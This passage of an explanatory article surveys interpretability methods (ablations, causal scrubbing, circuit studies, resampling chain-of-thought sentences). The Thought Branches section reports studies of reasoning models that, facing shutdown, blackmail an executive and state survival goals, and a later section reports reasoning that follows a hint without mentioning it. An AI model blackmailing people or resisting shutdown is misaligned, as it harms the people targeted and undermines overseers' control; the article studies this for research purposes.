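where d(x) is what distinguishes this input from others in the task. Mean ablation over the task removes d(x) and keeps the rest. In effect it is a conditional replacement, given the task, and it restores whatever the task predicts, as the generator restored the water around the ship.

Replacing an activation with one from a matched prompt that names Spain instead of France helps show how the model tells the two countries apart, but not which components it needs to answer at all. Using a broader reference set removes more of the information the activation carries. Zero ablation removes all of it, but may give the later layers a value they never received in training.

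Many researchers narrow the reference further by writing a corrupted version of the prompt that differs from the original in only a few words, rather than drawing X′ from the data. The replacement then preserves whatever the two prompts have in common.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, restricts the draws in order to test a hypothesis about what a component computes. Suppose the hypothesis is that a component's output matters only through some feature φ(x) of the input. Any two inputs with the same feature should then be interchangeable, so the test draws

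X′ from p( x′ | φ(x′) = φ(x) )

and replaces h(x) with h(X′). If the model behaves as before, the hypothesis passes. For a component that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, X′ can be any input.

A false hypothesis can pass the test when features are correlated. Suppose a component in an image classifier detects water, but a researcher thinks it detects ships. For a photograph of a ship at sea, the test draws other photographs of ships. If nearly all of them show water, the component's output will rarely change, and the hypothesis will look almost perfect. Photographs without ships expose the mistake, because a beach and a street are equivalent under the hypothesis but the component responds to them differently. A scrubbing test therefore needs inputs for which rival hypotheses predict different results.

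### An effect that depends on the ablation

A circuit is a small part of a model, usually a set of connections between components, that can perform a task while everything else is ablated. Finding one involves applying a keep-only test to the model's internals.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* whether models use different circuits for common and rare words. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and the model had to continue with the target. There were five conditions, with words drawn from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of them. To find each circuit, an algorithm removed connections one at a time as long as the model's output barely changed. The researchers ran it three times per condition on each of five small open language models from the Pythia family, which gave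 75 circuits.

Circuits for different bands contained somewhat different connections. To see whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the core of connections that all five conditions shared. They added the connections found for only one condition, then measured how much accuracy rose on that condition and on the others. They did this with three kinds of ablation for the remaining connections:

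| Model size | Resample: own / others | Zero: own / others | Mean: own / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.122 / 0.099 | −0.115 / −0.127 | 0.115 / 0.099 |
| 160 million | 0.304 / 0.282 | 0.127 / 0.127 | 0.401 / 0.386 |
| 410 million | 0.450 / 0.434 | 0.001 / 0.002 | 0.361 / 0.293 |
| 1 billion | 0.513 / 0.485 | 0.001 / 0.001 | 0.427 / 0.358 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.756 / 0.733 | 0.004 / 0.003 | 0.141 / 0.093 |

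Under resample ablation, the connections helped their own condition more than the other conditions by 0.016 to 0.029, a statistically significant difference in all five models. The difference was at most 0.012 under zero ablation and was not significant in any model under mean ablation. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the small advantage looks like a product of resample ablation rather than a sign of specialisation.

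The results support this only weakly. Zero ablation reduced the circuits of the three largest models to an accuracy of at most 0.5%, which left almost nothing to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was 0.048 to 0.069, larger than under resample ablation. A nonsignificant difference is also not necessarily zero. The shared core also scored close to zero there, so the gains are hard to interpret either way.

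On the researchers' second task, subject–verb agreement, one model had an advantage of 0.019 under resample ablation and almost none under the other two ablations. But when they compared the ablations directly, they found no significant difference. They warn that a result can be significant under one ablation and not under another even when the two ablations' results don't differ significantly. This caution also applies to the copying task.

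Their broader finding, that most of what these connections do is not specific to one band, is better supported. The other conditions got 81% to 97% of the benefit under resample ablation and 66% to 96% under mean ablation. The method can also detect specialisation. When the researchers trained small transformers to answer in two separate ways, connections found for one way gave no benefit for the other.

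The three ablations give such different accuracies partly because they remove different amounts of information. The corrupted prompt used for resample ablation differed from the original only in the five repeated words at the end. These models process text from left to right, so every component's output was identical in both prompts at the first 16 of the 21 positions. Ablating a connection changed nothing at those positions, so a connection that mattered only there would look unused, and information about the target word remained available outside the circuit.

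Mean ablation averages over prompts with different words, so it removes the words' identities at every position, while zero ablation removes everything. Average circuit accuracy ranged from 42% to 96% under resample ablation and from 14% to 68% under mean ablation. So whether a circuit can perform the task on its own depends on how much information the ablation leaves in place.

### Circuits shared between tasks

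In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits are consistent across examples and specific to one task. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest attributions. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of its examples.

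Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent across examples. With an attribution method called EAP-IG, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the components selected for an example. Zeroing the circuit usually did more damage than zeroing a random set with the same number of heads and blocks, so lost capacity alone did not explain the damage.

But the circuits were not specific. Zeroing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit. With RelP, a second attribution method, the gap was 5.4 points. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific, but their median coverage was only 3.9% with EAP-IG.

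Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they repeated their experiments with mean ablation, which suggests that the low specificity was not caused by using zero ablation. Zero ablation could have lowered specificity because it removes whatever a component supplies to every task.

The reference also affects which components enter a circuit. EAP-IG adapts Integrated Gradients to score a model's components. It multiplies the difference between a component's outputs for the original and corrupted prompts by an averaged gradient. Like a black pixel with a black baseline, a component with the same output for both prompts scores zero, however much the model depends on it. RelP uses the same difference but replaces the gradient, and that change alone produces very different circuits. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 (1 means identical), while EAP-IG's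 circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

### Controls for the size of the disturbance

An ablation can lower a model's score simply by disturbing the network, whatever the ablated component computed. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, zeroed about five to ten attention heads at a time in two reasoning models. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, zeroing heads from a circuit for trivia questions reduced the scores on all four mathematics and science tests to zero. The same kind of ablation in the 7-billion-parameter model raised its score on a mathematics competition from 40% to 50%, or three more problems out of 30. The drop in the smaller model may mean that it needs those heads to reason, or that its later layers cannot handle the zeros.

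*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) proposes a control that helps to separate these explanations and tests it on image classifiers. Mean ablation changes a block's output by Δ = E[h(X)] − h(x). The control instead adds the entries of Δ in a shuffled order, so that (3, 0, −1) might become (0, −1, 3). The shuffled change has the same size and enters at the same place, but it no longer corresponds to what the block computed. If the real ablation does more damage than the shuffled change, the block's content accounts for the difference.

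Ablating single blocks of MambaVision-T, a network that combines attention with another type of layer, lowered its accuracy on 50,000 photographs by an average of 0.34 percentage points. The shuffled control lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount, and the difference, averaged over blocks, was between −0.044 and 0.016 points. In two networks that use only attention, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 and 1.0 points more than the control did, so comparison with the control does detect content when a single block carries it.

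MambaVision's blocks do matter, however. Ablating all the blocks of one type together did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the single ablations did in total, far more than the shuffled controls did. When only one block is missing, the others can largely compensate.

Like mean ablation, the control cannot detect the contribution of a block whose output is constant over the reference set, because Δ and its shuffled version are both zero.

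### Resampling a sentence of reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often hundreds of sentences long, before they answer. The natural way to test a sentence's effect is to keep the text before it, have the model write a new sentence in its place, and let the model continue to a new answer. Deleting only the sentence would leave the later text unchanged, even though the model wrote that text partly in response to the sentence.

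Resampling a sentence of a model's reasoning from the model itself is a form of conditional replacement, but the conditional distribution does not have to be estimated because the model defines it. Every new sentence is one the model could have written at that point, so it often paraphrases the original.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, dealt with such repeats by filtering them out. They took ten difficult mathematics problems and collected one correct and one incorrect solution to each from a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters. For each sentence S_i, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that replaced it. They then measured the shift in the final answers:

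importance(S_i) = D_KL( p(A′ | T_i ≉ S_i) ‖ p(A) ).

A is the final answer when the sentence S_i stays, and A′ is the final answer when the model writes T_i instead. The condition T_i ≉ S_i keeps only replacements with a different meaning. Two sentences counted as different if the cosine similarity between their embeddings was below 0.8, the median in the data.

The effect of the filter follows from the earlier equation for restored evidence. Let a be the share of replacements that differ in meaning from the original sentence, Q the probability of the original answer when the sentence stays, and Q₀ the probability of that answer when a sentence with a different meaning replaces it. If replacements with the same meaning have the same effect as the original sentence, the probability of the original answer drops by a(Q − Q₀) without the filter and by Q − Q₀ with it.

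Suppose that the model repeats the idea 90% of the time, that Q is 0.9, and that Q₀ is 0.4. The unfiltered drop is then 0.05, and the filtered drop is 0.5.

Filtering reduces the sample size. In this example, only about ten of the 100 replacements pass, which gives Q₀ a standard error of about 0.15. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten. The threshold is also arbitrary, because a median counts half of all replacements as different regardless of their meaning. Two sentences that differ only in a number may count as similar even if they lead to different answers.

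With the filter, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had more influence than calculations or recalled facts. In an older test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once, calculations had the largest effect. The two tests differed on a problem about how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model was at first heading toward 20 because it counted four binary digits per hexadecimal digit and overlooked a leading zero. Sentence 13 introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal, and the chance of reaching the right answer, 19, rose sharply. The forced-answer test missed this effect because the model had not yet done the calculation.

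Calculations were also among the sentences the model most often repeated in similar form. Once the model has written a plan, the plan largely determines the arithmetic that follows.

### When the idea returns later

The filter checks only the sentence that directly replaces the original, so the same idea can come back a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore also searched the rest of the text. In their main scenario, an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive is having an affair and is about to have the assistant wiped. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence.

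Their resilience score measures how hard an idea is to remove. The procedure resamples the text from the chosen sentence onwards and finds the new sentence closest to the original. If the match is close enough, it resamples again from that point. The score is the number of rounds the idea survives. A second score uses only the traces in which the idea never returns:

importance++(S_i) = D_KL( p(A′ | T_j ≉ S_i for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ).

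Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove, lasting only about one to four rounds. They also had negligible importance, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan scored higher. The simpler score from *Thought Anchors* was about equal for all types of sentence.

Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation statements are rationalisations rather than causes of the blackmail. They do not consider this definitive, because a model's internal workings may differ from what it writes. The prompt also still includes the emails saying that the assistant will be wiped at 5 p.m., and a model can act on that threat without stating survival as a goal.

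The high score for plans is harder to interpret because the formula selects traces by what happens after the removal. Suppose replacing a planning sentence has no effect, and half of the new traces still end in blackmail, but only after stating the plan again. The traces that never mention the plan then contain no blackmail, so the sentence gets a high score. Resampling each time the plan returns should reduce this problem, but it can't remove it if blackmail is hardly possible without a plan. The same selection would tend to raise the score for self-preservation statements if they usually accompany blackmail, which makes their low score more convincing.

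### Handwritten sentences

Earlier researchers often edited a chain of thought by hand. Macar and colleagues compared this with resampling by inserting sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model or from the same model in a different context. These three kinds of sentences were chosen without regard to the kept text, as in fixed and marginal replacement, and they had little effect on the blackmail rate. Sentences that the model had generated at that point in the text had larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail.

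The model's immediate reactions differed less. It carried on as if nothing had happened after 24.5% of handwritten sentences and 11.4% of resampled ones. It changed its plan at similar rates, after 64.7% of handwritten sentences and 67.4% of resampled ones.

Macar and colleagues conclude that artificial edits can understate the causal influence of reasoning. But the model receives only the text, so a sentence would have the same effect whoever wrote it. The resampled sentences must have worked better because of their content. They may have fitted the context more naturally, or been more specific about the plan than a handwritten sentence like "Actually, I'm not sure about this." The experiment does not separate these explanations.

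### Importance relative to the model's own expectation

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, argue that importance should take into account what the model was going to write anyway. They use a quantity from reinforcement learning called the advantage:

advantage = Q − V.

V is the probability of the original final answer just before the step, averaged over everything the model might write next, and Q is the same probability just after the step. Because V includes the cases in which the model repeats the idea, it equals (1 − a)Q + aQ₀ under the same assumption as before. The advantage, Q − V, is therefore a(Q − Q₀), which is the same as the drop without the filter.

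In the example above, the advantage is 0.05. Du and colleagues call a step consequential only if the absolute value of its advantage exceeds 0.1, so this one would not count, although the answer depends heavily on the idea. They defend such results with the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression and gets it right from any point in its reasoning. A step that works out part of the expression is necessary, but its advantage is zero because the model would have written it anyway.

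They also criticise the scores in *Thought Anchors*. A divergence does not show whether a step moved the model towards or away from its final answer, and it can reflect shifts between answers that are not being studied. The filter also becomes unreliable when nearly all the replacements are similar to the original.

Consequential steps are rare when measured by advantage. They made up 1.8% of the steps in one small model's mathematics solutions and were hard to recognise from the text. In a geometry problem, two steps suggested there might be an error, but only one changed the probability of the final answer, raising it from about 52% to 94%.

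Advantage is the better measure for finding where a solution changed course. To test whether an answer depends on an idea, researchers need Q − Q₀, even if the model would almost always have had that idea. The same continuations provide both measures, so researchers can report a and Q − Q₀ separately instead of only their product.

The result depends on what stays in the prompt. Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 moral questions, with and without a hint such as "An expert thinks the answer is B." At least one step was consequential in 58% of the responses without the hint, but in only 15% of those with it. In the example they show, the probability of the final answer was close to 1 from the start, so no later step could raise it much.

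Conversely, Macar and colleagues removed the hint. They chose 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint had made a wrong answer more common, and for each they selected a chain of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then moved the opening sentences of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual.

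The two experiments used different models and questions, but their results are consistent. While the hint is in the prompt, the model can reuse it each time it rewrites a step, and the written reasoning seems to make little difference. After the hint is removed, the reasoning itself leads the model to the hinted answer.
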